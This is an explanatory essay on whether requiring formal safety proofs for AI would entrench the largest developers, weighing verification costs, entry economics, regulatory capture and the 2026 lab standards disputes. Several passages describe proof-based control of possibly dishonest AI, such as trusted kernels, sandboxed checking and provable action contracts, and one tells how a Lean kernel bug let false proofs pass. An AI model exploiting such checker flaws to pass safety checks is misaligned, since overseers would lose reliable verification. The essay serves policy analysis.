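# Would requiring safety proofs for AI entrench the largest developers?

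## What a proof requirement would ask of an AI developer

A proof requirement is a law, or a rule built into computer hardware, that lets an AI system run or go on sale only if its developer supplies a machine-checkable mathematical proof that the system meets a safety specification. Some AI safety researchers propose such a rule for powerful systems. Critics object that only the largest developers could afford the specialists, approved tools and outside reviewers, so the rule would shut out new competitors. No jurisdiction has adopted one. Today's laws on the most capable AI models require developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents or undergo audits.

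The proposal draws on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs. Ordinary testing checks a program's results on a sample of inputs, whereas verification proves that no input gives a wrong result, provided someone has first specified exactly what counts as wrong.

### A small verified program

The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses a program that computes the absolute value of a whole number. Given a number x, the program returns a number y, which is −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. A first specification is that the result is never negative (y ≥ 0). The proof has two cases: if x < 0, then −x is positive, and if x ≥ 0, the program returns x, which is not negative. These cases cover infinitely many inputs, and Dafny finds the proof automatically.

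The specification is the weak point. A program that ignores its input and always returns 0 also satisfies y ≥ 0, and Dafny would accept it. To exclude that program, the programmer must add that y equals x or −x. No proof tool would have flagged the omission, because the first proof was valid. Somebody had to notice that the specification was weaker than intended.

A verifier can also reject a correct program. When Dafny rejects a program, either the code violates the specification or the prover failed to find a proof, and according to the tutorial it can be difficult to tell which. Under a proof requirement, failure to find a proof would keep a safe system off the market until someone found one.

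Specifications for real software can be nearly as short. *Lean* (2026), a lecture by Leo de Moura, chief architect of the Lean proof language, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for any data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte). A tester then found two bugs, neither of which contradicted the theorem, according to the tester's account quoted in a forum thread by bumbledraven, *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One bug let an attacker disable the program, which no specification forbade. The other was in the C++ software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed to be sound.

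Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. With only two symbols, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, which is over a trillion when n is 40. A checker reads one string from beginning to end and tests each step against the rules, in time proportional to the length. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), one of the two papers behind the proposed rule, cites a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python. The paper also explains that splitting a proof of length 2n into two halves makes long proofs more feasible to find, because it reduces the number of candidates from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is a reduction from about a trillion to about two million. The split requires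 finding a suitable halfway statement, which AI systems have become good at.

Because proofs are so easy to check, nobody has to trust the person or program that found them. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's proof checker, explains that bugs in the search do not matter when a small checking program, the kernel, examines the result. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the finished proof to a certificate in cryptography, which a suspicious party can verify without knowing how it was produced. An AI system that might be dishonest could therefore write its own safety proof. A regulator would have to trust the checker and understand the specification, but would not have to read the proof.

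### The two proposals as rules

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, who heads the company Beneficial AI Research, propose requiring every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that its chips run only proof-carrying code. This is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy stated conditions, an idea from George Necula's 1998 doctoral thesis. Riskier programs would have to meet stricter specifications.

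Tegmark and Omohundro compare the rule to drug approval. Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration that the drug meets safety standards. An AI developer would likewise have to show compliance before deployment, but the hardware would enforce the rule, so no court would need to punish violations afterwards. They also expect the rule to draw industry money into safety research, as drug approval draws it into clinical trials. The comparison is loose because a proof checker only returns yes or no. Drug regulators use judgement as they weigh statistical evidence, but under a proof requirement all the judgement has to go into the specification beforehand.

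Since the check sits in the chip, it would apply to anyone who runs code on that chip, including a hobbyist with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that under the rule, most powerful systems in use would no longer be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, developers would train a neural network to discover a useful algorithm, then have AI tools rewrite the algorithm as conventional code, together with its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro think provable safety is worth "possibly large amounts of expense". They compare the expense with a world economy of $105 trillion a year and ask whether survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

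The second proposal is broader and less tied to hardware. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, argue that above some threshold of risk or capability the burden of demonstrating safety should lie with the developer. Makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already carry such a burden. The paper leaves the level of the threshold open and spends most of its length on what would count as a demonstration. A guarantee has three components:

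- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is.
- A *specification* is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, ideally settled by public deliberation.
- A *verifier* produces a checkable certificate that the system satisfies the specification, given the world model.

A rule that nobody may log in without valid credentials requires little world modelling because it concerns only a program's inputs and outputs. For a rule that nobody may come to harm, someone has to model how an output leads to an injury. The certificate can be either an outright proof of safety or a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as giving strong guarantees. Standardised test suites, which developers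 commonly use as evidence today, are at level 2.

A valid proof guarantees nothing about the real world if the world model is wrong, and the paper gives a formula for how quickly the errors add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers n steps, the system will meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error of one in a thousand per step, a proof covering a thousand steps guarantees only about a 37 percent chance of meeting the specification. Raising that to 99.9 percent requires cutting the error to about one in a million per step. Validating a world model to that standard could easily cost more than building it.

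Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI system itself to be opaque, because the verifier can judge just the actions it proposes. *Regulating AGI*, a later essay by Omohundro, develops this version under the name "provable contracts". A small program sits between the AI and the software, network or machine it would act on. The AI submits each action with a proof that the action obeys the contract, and the action goes ahead only if the proof passes. A proof requirement could thus mean one proof about a whole program before it runs, or many small proofs while it runs, and the two would distribute costs quite differently.

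One objection is that no such guarantee is possible for a general-purpose model. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) likens the task to building a computer that nobody can misuse, for instance by emailing a blackmail threat. This objection is strong against a specification that tries to cover every harm, but much weaker against a narrow one, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesis machine provably cannot make certain pathogens, or that a chip provably stops working outside a permitted area. Both proposals recommend starting with narrow properties like these. How much a proof requirement would cost therefore depends heavily on how much the legislator tries to include in the specification.

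Policy debate has so far focused on requirements much weaker than proofs. In the United States, the federal framework for evaluating new models is voluntary, though a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, reports that senior economic advisers have argued for releasing frontier models only after they have been shown to be safe. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* already raises the complaint about competition against a framework proposed by the AI company Anthropic, under which large developers would face outside evaluation and recurring reports. A duty to supply proofs would be a heavier burden, though part of the checking would take almost no work.

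### Six costs and how often they fall due

A proof requirement would impose six costs on a developer. Their effect on competition depends on how large each cost is and how often someone has to pay it. A cost may arise once for the whole industry, once per developer, once per release of a new or changed model, or once per deployment, meaning each new setting in which the system is used.

| Cost | How often it falls due |
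|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Once per industry for common properties; once per deployment for rules peculiar to a use |
| Building and validating the world model | Once per industry for shared science and hardware; once per deployment for the particular setting |
| Proof search | Once per release; continuously if every action needs its own proof |
| Accredited toolchain | Once per industry to build, with permanent upkeep; once per developer to adopt |
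| Outside review | Once per release; again for a deployment that changes the assumptions |
| Repeating the work after a change | Once per release; also at each renewal if permission to deploy expires |

The entries for the *specification* depend on whether a rule is general or specific to one use. Omohundro expects that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could write contracts for security and correctness that many uses would share. But Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the right specification depends on context. A self-driving car needs traffic rules, while a system for medical research might need a limit on how dangerous its molecules may be. Nobody yet knows how to write a specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and an industry could spend a great deal trying.

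Views on which part of the work is hardest have also changed. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro said the really hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) identifies the formal statement as the bottleneck and the proof as the tractable part. That essay is about mathematics, where experts usually agree on what a theorem means. They are much further from agreeing on what "harm" means, so its conclusion probably holds more strongly for AI safety.

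Omohundro warns that building the *world model* would take "enormous effort", because each field, from physics to economics, has to be turned into precise mathematics. Much of this knowledge is already in textbooks and manuals, and AI can help translate it, but a formal version is typically four to ten times as long as the original. Every developer who uses a chip could share one model of how it behaves, but each hospital would need its own model of its wards and staff. Dalrymple and colleagues would add monitoring during operation, to catch signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system that can take over safely, both specific to each deployment.

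*Proof search* must be repeated for each release because a proof applies to one particular program. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees impose "a very high burden" of specialised labour even for simple software, and they hoped AI could do much of that work. If each action needs its own proof, the cost grows with use, like the cost of electricity, and is no longer a fixed compliance cost, meaning a cost of obeying a rule that stays the same however much a firm sells.

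The *accredited toolchain* is the set of verification programs whose results a regulator accepts. Its core may be small but needs constant maintenance. In July 2026, the release notes of Lean (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that an attacker could get a false proof past both checkers by combining it with an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developers have since fixed.

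Lean's manual prescribes stricter checks than usual for proofs from sources as untrustworthy as an unaligned AI. The user writes the theorem in a trusted environment, builds the submitted proof in an isolated one, then exports the result and replays it through Lean's kernel and outside checkers. The July fault got past even these checks. A regulator that relied on such tools would need a way to withdraw and recheck certificates, and each developer would need staff who could keep up with the approved versions of the tools.

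A proof requirement would still need *outside review*, because a machine can check only the proof. People have to judge whether the specification matches the law's purpose and whether the world model fits the facts. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a family of proposals under which governments would license private organisations to certify developers, at the developers' expense. The proposals concern certification in general and don't involve proofs. Under a proof requirement, the same reviewers could leave the proof to a machine and concentrate on its assumptions, though reviewing those may be the slower part of the job.

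How much of a proof a developer must redo after changing a system depends on the system's structure. Dafny verifies each piece of a program using only the specifications of the other pieces, not their code, so a programmer can rewrite one piece and reprove it alone as long as its specification stays the same. Retraining a neural network typically changes many of its parameters at once, and it is unclear how much of an old proof would still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall once good specifications and methods exist. They also suggest approving some systems for a limited period, after which a system that fails re-verification must shut down or switch to a safe mode. Each proof would be easier because it would cover a shorter period, but the developer would have to produce proofs more often.

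### When a compliance cost is a barrier to entry

Economists have argued for decades about what counts as a barrier to entry. *Barriers to Entry* (2006), the record of an OECD debate among competition authorities, generally describes one as an impediment that makes it harder for a firm to enter a market. Some scholars count an obstacle only if existing firms did not face it when they entered, while others count anything that hinders entry and reduces competition.

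Under the strict definition of a barrier to entry, a proof requirement that bound every developer from the same day might not be a barrier, while one that exempted models already on sale clearly would be. A middle definition is the most useful for the dispute over safety proofs. It treats a barrier to entry as a cost or rule that an entrant must overcome and that weighs less on incumbents, the firms already established in the market.

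The same compliance cost can burden large developers less than small ones. At a hypothetical $50 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend half. Costs incurred once per developer or once per release have this effect. Costs per deployment are closer to proportional to sales, because a firm with few customers has few deployments to verify. For costs incurred once per industry, the effect depends on who pays them and whether that party lets others use the result.

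Time can be as much of an obstacle as money. The OECD record notes that merely slowing the entry of new firms can harm consumers, and that many competition agencies use two years as the line between minor and serious delays. It lists safety standards among the rules that may delay entry unnecessarily, sometimes because incumbents lobbied for them. An AI developer that spent two years looking for a proof or waiting for a reviewer would launch against rivals several model generations ahead.

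## The case that a proof requirement would entrench the largest firms

The objection starts from the fact that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. Suppose again that compliance costs every developer $50 million a year, an invented figure. That is 0.25% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 50% for one with $100 million. If neither lost customers by raising prices, the large developer would have to raise them by 0.25% to recover the cost, and the small one by 50%.

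If both developers had a 10% profit margin before the rule, the large one's profit would fall from $2 billion to $1.95 billion, while the small one would go from a $10 million profit to a $40 million loss. A firm willing to spend 2% of its revenue on compliance would need $2.5 billion in revenue to cover the $50 million cost. An entrant is in a worse position than either developer because it must pay before it has sold anything, using money its investors may never recover.

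### How many firms a market can support

These percentages show who would struggle but not how many firms a market would lose. Economists can estimate that number with a model of competition that dates back to Cournot (1838). Suppose n identical firms sell the same product. The price P falls in a straight line as total output Q rises, so P = a − bQ, where a is the price at which nobody buys and b is how fast the price falls. Each unit costs c to supply. Each firm chooses its output q assuming its rivals will not change theirs.

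1. A firm's profit before fixed costs is (P − c)q. When every firm makes its best choice, each one produces q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1)).
2. At that output the mark-up P − c equals (a − c) / (n + 1), so more firms mean a thinner margin for each.
3. Multiplying output by mark-up gives each firm a profit of (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²) before fixed costs.
4. Firms enter until that profit only just covers the fixed costs. Call the ordinary fixed cost of being in the business K and the fixed compliance cost F. Setting the profit equal to K + F and solving gives n + 1 = (a − c) / √(b(K + F)).

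So n + 1 is proportional to 1/√(K + F), and the rule multiplies it by √(K/(K + F)). The size of that reduction depends only on how large the compliance cost, F, is relative to K, the amount firms already spend to be in the market.

The two values of K used here are also invented. If K is $1 billion a year at the frontier (the market for the most capable general models), adding $50 million multiplies n + 1 by √(1000/1050), a fall of about 2%. If K is $5 million a year in a market for specialised models, such as ones that read X-rays, adding the same $50 million multiplies n + 1 by √(5/55), a fall of about 70%. The table applies the formula to markets that each support ten firms without the rule.

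| Ordinary fixed cost (K) | Fall in n + 1 when F is $50 million | Firms the market then supports | Rise in mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | 9.7 | 2% |
| $100 million | 18% | 8.0 | 22% |
| $50 million | 29% | 6.8 | 41% |
| $5 million | 70% | 2.3 | 232% |

The formula gives fractions of a firm, but in practice the last firm either covers its costs or leaves. In the bottom row, the number of competitors falls from ten to two, and customers pay more than three times the old mark-up. Market growth could offset some of this. A 5% rise in the number of customers would return the frontier market to where it started, but the specialised market would have to grow elevenfold to recover.

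In this model, the rule barely affects a would-be rival to OpenAI or Anthropic, because that firm already has to find a billion dollars for everything else. Yet critics of safety rules often focus on such a rival and say it could not afford the paperwork. Mills (2026) similarly argues in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that, in the actual market, the price and scarcity of advanced chips shut out most start-ups before compliance costs become a factor. The harm would fall mainly on small and specialised developers, whom critics seldom discuss.

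A proof requirement could still reduce competition at the frontier, though more slowly. If some future frontier developers begin as specialised ones, a rule that leaves fewer firms in specialised markets also leaves fewer later challengers. New firms do reach the frontier. People who had quit OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated slowdown*, and five years later it was one of the firms that others accused of wanting to keep competitors out.

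The model assumes identical firms and identical products, whereas specialised developers survive largely by selling something their rivals don't. If a niche has only one supplier, the product disappears when that firm leaves. The model also assumes the same compliance cost for every system, but a proof about a large general system would probably cost far more than one about an X-ray reader. If F were $500 million at the frontier, n + 1 would fall there by 18% instead of 2%. And because the model assumes that firms enter until profits reach zero, it cannot show an incumbent gaining from the rule. Real incumbents have already spent much of K and cannot get it back, so they will stay as long as sales cover their running costs, while an entrant must still spend all of K + F.

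The argument also leaves out demand. A hospital that would otherwise never buy from an unknown start-up might do so if the product came with a proof that the hospital's staff or a regulator could check. Entrants lack the incumbents' reputation, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on who supplies it. For some entrants, the extra sales could outweigh the cost of the proof, but only if the specification covers something the customer cares about.

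### How an incumbent can profit from a costly rule

A rule that costs an incumbent money may still leave it better off. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that tries to drive out competitors by selling below cost loses money now in the hope of charging more later. Raising competitors' costs is less risky because they respond by selling less or charging more, which lets the incumbent raise its own price straight away, even if none of them goes out of business.

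The incumbent gains if its price rises by more than its average cost. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the rule adds $50 million to costs, or 0.25% of revenue, so it gains from any price rise above 0.25% that doesn't drive customers away. A 1% rise would bring in $200 million.

The standard example is a coal mining case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965. A small mining company alleged that the miners' union and the large operators had agreed on an industry-wide wage, knowing that small mines could not pay it. The large mines were more mechanised, so a higher wage added less to their cost per ton. A proof requirement would have a similar effect, because incumbents would almost certainly need fewer scarce specialists per dollar of sales than their smaller rivals.

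Whether the strategy would work for AI depends on which rivals hold down an incumbent's prices. A developer of X-ray software puts no pressure on the price of a general chatbot, so OpenAI would gain nothing if that developer's costs rose. Open-weight models do put pressure on prices, because a business can often run one in place of a paid service. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes closed-model labs, which keep their parameters private, as standing to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models. By Salop and Scheffman's logic, an incumbent would most want costs to rise for open-weight models.

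The strategy also works only if the incumbent can comply, and at present this is a serious weakness in the objection. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that under their rule most powerful systems would no longer be neural networks. A company whose products are all neural networks would lose most of its business when such a rule took effect, and a rule that no company could meet would not protect incumbents. Incumbents would have a motive to support a proof requirement once they could meet it and others could not. It therefore matters when the rule takes effect and who controls the tools that find proofs.

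### What proofs would add to the usual burden

Much of the argument so far would apply to any fixed cost, including an audit. Proofs would bring further difficulties, and the first is that few people can produce them. When a law suddenly requires everyone to hire from a small profession, it raises wages and therefore the cost of complying with it.

Past a certain point, money doesn't help. Suppose 1,000 people in the world can do this work and each proof occupies 50 of them for a year. Then at most 20 developers can comply in a year, at any wage. If the three largest firms hire 200 each, enough are left for eight others. Those three firms may have no wish to hurt anyone, since cautious managers facing a new legal duty tend to overstaff. (These numbers are invented too, and AI that finds proofs would change them greatly.)

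A proof is also all or nothing, whereas a developer that runs short of money can commission a shorter audit or fewer tests and still have a result that counts for something. Because a verifier can fail to find a proof for a safe system, every developer runs a risk unrelated to the quality of its work, and large developers can spread that risk across products. If one search in five fails to find a proof within the year, a firm with a single product has a one in five chance of having nothing to sell. For a firm with ten products whose searches fail independently, the chance is about one in ten million. Similar products would tend to fail together, so the second figure understates the large firm's risk, but the gap would remain wide.

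Open-weight models are the hardest case. Users routinely fine-tune these models, which means training them further on the user's own data, and this changes their parameters. A proof about the original model doesn't automatically cover a modified one, so each modified version would need its own proof. The original developer can't supply these proofs in advance because it doesn't know what users will change. Suppose users produce 2,000 modified versions and each proof costs $25,000. The total is $50 million, as in the earlier example, but it is now split among 2,000 people, many of whom earn nothing from the work. Most would give up or use the unmodified model, which would leave the original developer in control of what the model does.

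How much a proof requirement would burden people who modify models depends on the form of the rule. A law that covered only sales would leave a university laboratory free to modify a model for its own use. The chip-level rule that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would restrict the laboratory too, because it applies whenever code runs. Omohundro's provable contracts would burden people who modify models much less, because the proofs cover each action rather than the model behind it. Someone could retrain the model every evening without changing the checker or the contract, but the model would still have to be good enough to produce a valid proof for each action.

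Stricter rules for open weights have a safety rationale, regardless of who profits from them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, Axios reports. Supporters of open models value this loss of control because it means no single company can decide who uses them. A proof requirement would settle that disagreement mostly in Amodei's favour.

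### Who would write the specification

Firms also help write the rules that bind them. Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power would use the state to control entry. Firms can do this because each has a great deal at stake and each voter very little, so firms pay for lobbyists and expert advice while hardly any voters follow the matter.

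One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes in the United States. Fifty-five years later, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in the Michigan newspaper The Alpena News, used the same example in the AI debate, noting that the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years.

The board had discretion, so it could turn down an applicant because the existing airlines objected. A proof checker can't be lobbied and accepts any valid proof from anyone, which supporters of proofs can fairly count as an advantage over licensing. But the people who write the specification, approve the world model and choose the accredited tools would still have discretion. A specification could require every action to pass through a type of monitor that one company already operates, or refer to a world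 model that only firms with millions of users have the data to validate. Either clause would look like a technical detail to an outsider, and most of the people able to spot the problem would probably work for the companies concerned.

A formal specification must at least be exact, and if the government publishes it, an entrant can find out whether it rules out the entrant's own product. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House, by contrast, had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, that only the big companies had read it, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right wanted it published. Such secrecy gives incumbents a head start without requiring anything of them, so a proof requirement with a public specification would be an improvement.

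In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues at length that capture of AI safety rules is likely and could do severe harm. He observes that earlier writers had mostly mentioned the danger in passing. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has warned that licences for powerful models would favour large firms over small and open-source ones. Both are discussing safety regulation broadly, and a proof requirement would be an unusually demanding form of it.

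### The dispute of 2026

The public dispute over regulatory capture intensified sharply in 2026. Leading developers had been asking for regulation since at least 2023, and critics had already accused them of seeking capture. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded to Anthropic's warning about an AI-powered cyberattack by telling a US senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Fortune (2025) reports that LeCun saw the warning as a way to get legislators to restrict open-source models. In 2026 the labs' proposals became more detailed.

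In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a US-led international forum to certify countries, companies and safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made the fixed-cost argument that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

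In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that companies must slow the growth of its capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, and mentions that Anthropic's past support for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture.

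The legal difficulty is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. According to Mills, Amodei asked the US government either to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, had introduced a bill in July to let AI labs share information about threats, and its sponsors say the ban on price-fixing would stay intact. But an agreement to slow down resembles a cartel more than sharing threat reports does, because competitors who jointly limit how fast their products improve are limiting a form of competition, whatever their reasons.

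Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, published the angriest reply the next day, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them. He calls the leading labs' plan "a cartel by any other name" and offers two precedents. In 1985 European car makers obtained an exemption from competition law on the ground that manufacturers of such complex, safety-critical products needed to control who sold and serviced them. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating agencies an official status without publishing how others could earn it. Twenty-five years later, Gomez writes, there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

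Gomez simplifies the history of the rating agencies a little. The commission recognised four more firms in those years, but mergers brought the number back to three, as the economist Lawrence White recounts in *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010). The example is still useful in this debate, though it is a stronger argument against appointed auditors than against proofs, because a proof requirement has to state in advance what a developer must prove. A regulator that kept an official list of approved proof tools or reviewers, with no published way to get onto it, would repeat the commission's mistake.

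Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been planning a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Amodei's essay appeared. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. It also reported that the idea came from Hassabis, who had written that the money should come mostly from industry, to attract talent and pay for large-scale testing. The labs' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms.

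Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then decided to set up a standards body without the government and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said what enforcement powers it would have. If safety proofs became mandatory, a body like this would be an obvious candidate to choose the approved tools, and its three founders would have the most to gain from that choice.

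On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, common measurements and incident reports, and for the United States to take the lead. Huamani reports that earlier that month the company said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements.

Critics from different backgrounds argued that incumbents should not write their own rules. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the idea of a regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said frontier AI was too powerful to centralise. Fortune (2026) quotes the warning about long queues and counters it with computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's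 a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said the AI giants wanted "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

Many of these people have interests of their own. Gomez sells models in competition with the three labs, and LeCun's employer at the time was a leading publisher of open-weight models. Their interests don't make them wrong, just as Amodei's don't make the warnings about safety false. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, handles this better than most. He allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, while pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even an honest company with a large market share will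 tend to propose rules it can accept. Amodei's sincerity doesn't change how a rule would affect entrants, which depends on what the rule says.

The labs have not ignored this point. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that Amodei repeatedly says regulation should spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. If the entry model is roughly right, such an exemption would matter more than any other part of the law, because it would protect the markets where a fixed cost does the most harm. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, has suggested a remedy for the problem of who writes the standards. After AI executives proposed a shared standards framework to the G7 governments, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it, provided that governments and civil society take part and the results are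 enforceable.

The labs have kept pressing for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei sketches legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

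Amodei's five elements don't include proofs, and the critics don't discuss them either. The dispute is over testing, auditing, standards and the right of competitors to coordinate. Hardly anyone has published the entrenchment argument about proof requirements in particular, most likely because no government has come close to adopting one. The argument therefore has to be extended to cover proofs. The claim about fixed costs carries over directly, but the claim that incumbents are lobbying for the rule does not, because they are lobbying for something else.

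### Whether capture would make the rule too strict or too weak

People who study AI policy have worried more that regulatory capture would produce light regulation than heavy regulation, although critics of the labs usually assume that captured regulation is heavy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them said companies exert influence through agenda-setting, meaning control over which problems and solutions come up for discussion. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research.

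If these experts are right, the most likely result of capture is that a proof requirement never passes, which would suit an industry whose current products could not meet one. The next most likely is a requirement with a weak specification, which companies could meet by presenting a valid proof of something that hardly matters. The Dafny tutorial, for example, includes a specification that a program can satisfy by always returning zero.

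The study is limited evidence here because its seventeen interviews record what informed people feared, not how often capture occurs or which form it takes. The interviews also predate the labs' 2026 proposals, and some of those experts might answer differently now. Still, the planned standards authority fits their fears at least as well as it fits Gomez's, because a private body with no government oversight or stated enforcement powers could be weak regulation that prevents stronger regulation.

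A weak rule can also exclude new entrants. Legislators might adopt an undemanding specification but require approved tools, licensed reviewers and annual renewals. The proof would then be easy and do little to improve safety, but developers, including new entrants, would still have to pay the $50 million every year. Incumbents would have little reason to object to such a law.

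## The case that shared tools and automated proof would keep compliance cheap

The $50 million bill in the examples so far is based on every developer starting from nothing, writing its own specification, building its own world model and hiring its own specialists to find proofs. Supporters of proofs argue instead that much of the work has to be done only once, that a public body could publish the results, and that AI could do most of the rest. Different people have made these claims for different reasons, and some could be true even if others are false.

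### Paying once instead of every time

Dalrymple and colleagues compare proofs with testing. Thorough tests are expensive, and a developer presumably has to pay for them again with each new AI system. With proofs, they argue, most of the cost could come at the beginning. Once someone has found satisfactory specifications and verification methods that scale, developers could probably verify new systems "at a much lower marginal cost". They worry that a high "safety tax", the extra cost of building a system safely, tempts developers to cut corners. They were not writing about competition between large and small firms.

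Proofs save money only after they recover their upfront cost. Suppose testing costs $3 million per release, while proofs cost $40 million once for specifications and methods, plus $1 million per release (all invented figures). Proofs then save $2 million per release and recover the $40 million after 20 releases. That would take five years for a single developer with four releases a year, but six months for ten such developers sharing the specifications and methods.

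Developers would save nothing if each proof cost more than a round of testing, or if they had to pay for both proofs and tests. The second is quite likely. Dalrymple and colleagues place their own methods at the expensive end of the range of safety assessments, and they recommend several layers of protection, so a regulator who followed their advice would require proofs as well as tests.

Spreading a cost over many systems also favours the developer with the most systems. An incumbent that spent $40 million on private foundations and used them for 40 releases would pay $2 million per release, including $1 million for the proof. An entrant with one product would pay $41 million. Taken alone, the first claim supports the critics, because it describes an economy of scale. Entrants benefit only if they can use the same foundations.

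The claim also depends on specifications remaining useful after the systems they were written for are replaced. A rule that a DNA synthesis machine must not make certain pathogens could last for years with small additions. A specification for a chatbot that answers questions may be useless for an agent that moves money between bank accounts, and someone would then have to pay to redo much of the foundational work. AI developers change their products quickly, so this condition is hard to meet.

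### Publishing the shared parts

The second claim is that the foundations could be public. Omohundro, for example, thinks standards bodies could write provable contracts for many users to share. An entrant would download such a contract instead of writing its own, and would know that its larger rivals had to meet the same terms.

Omohundro also describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. Versions already exist for general proof languages such as Lean. A start-up could use one to convince a regulator or a customer that its program meets a specification without handing over the program, which may be its only valuable asset. Reviewers would still have to examine the specification and the world model.

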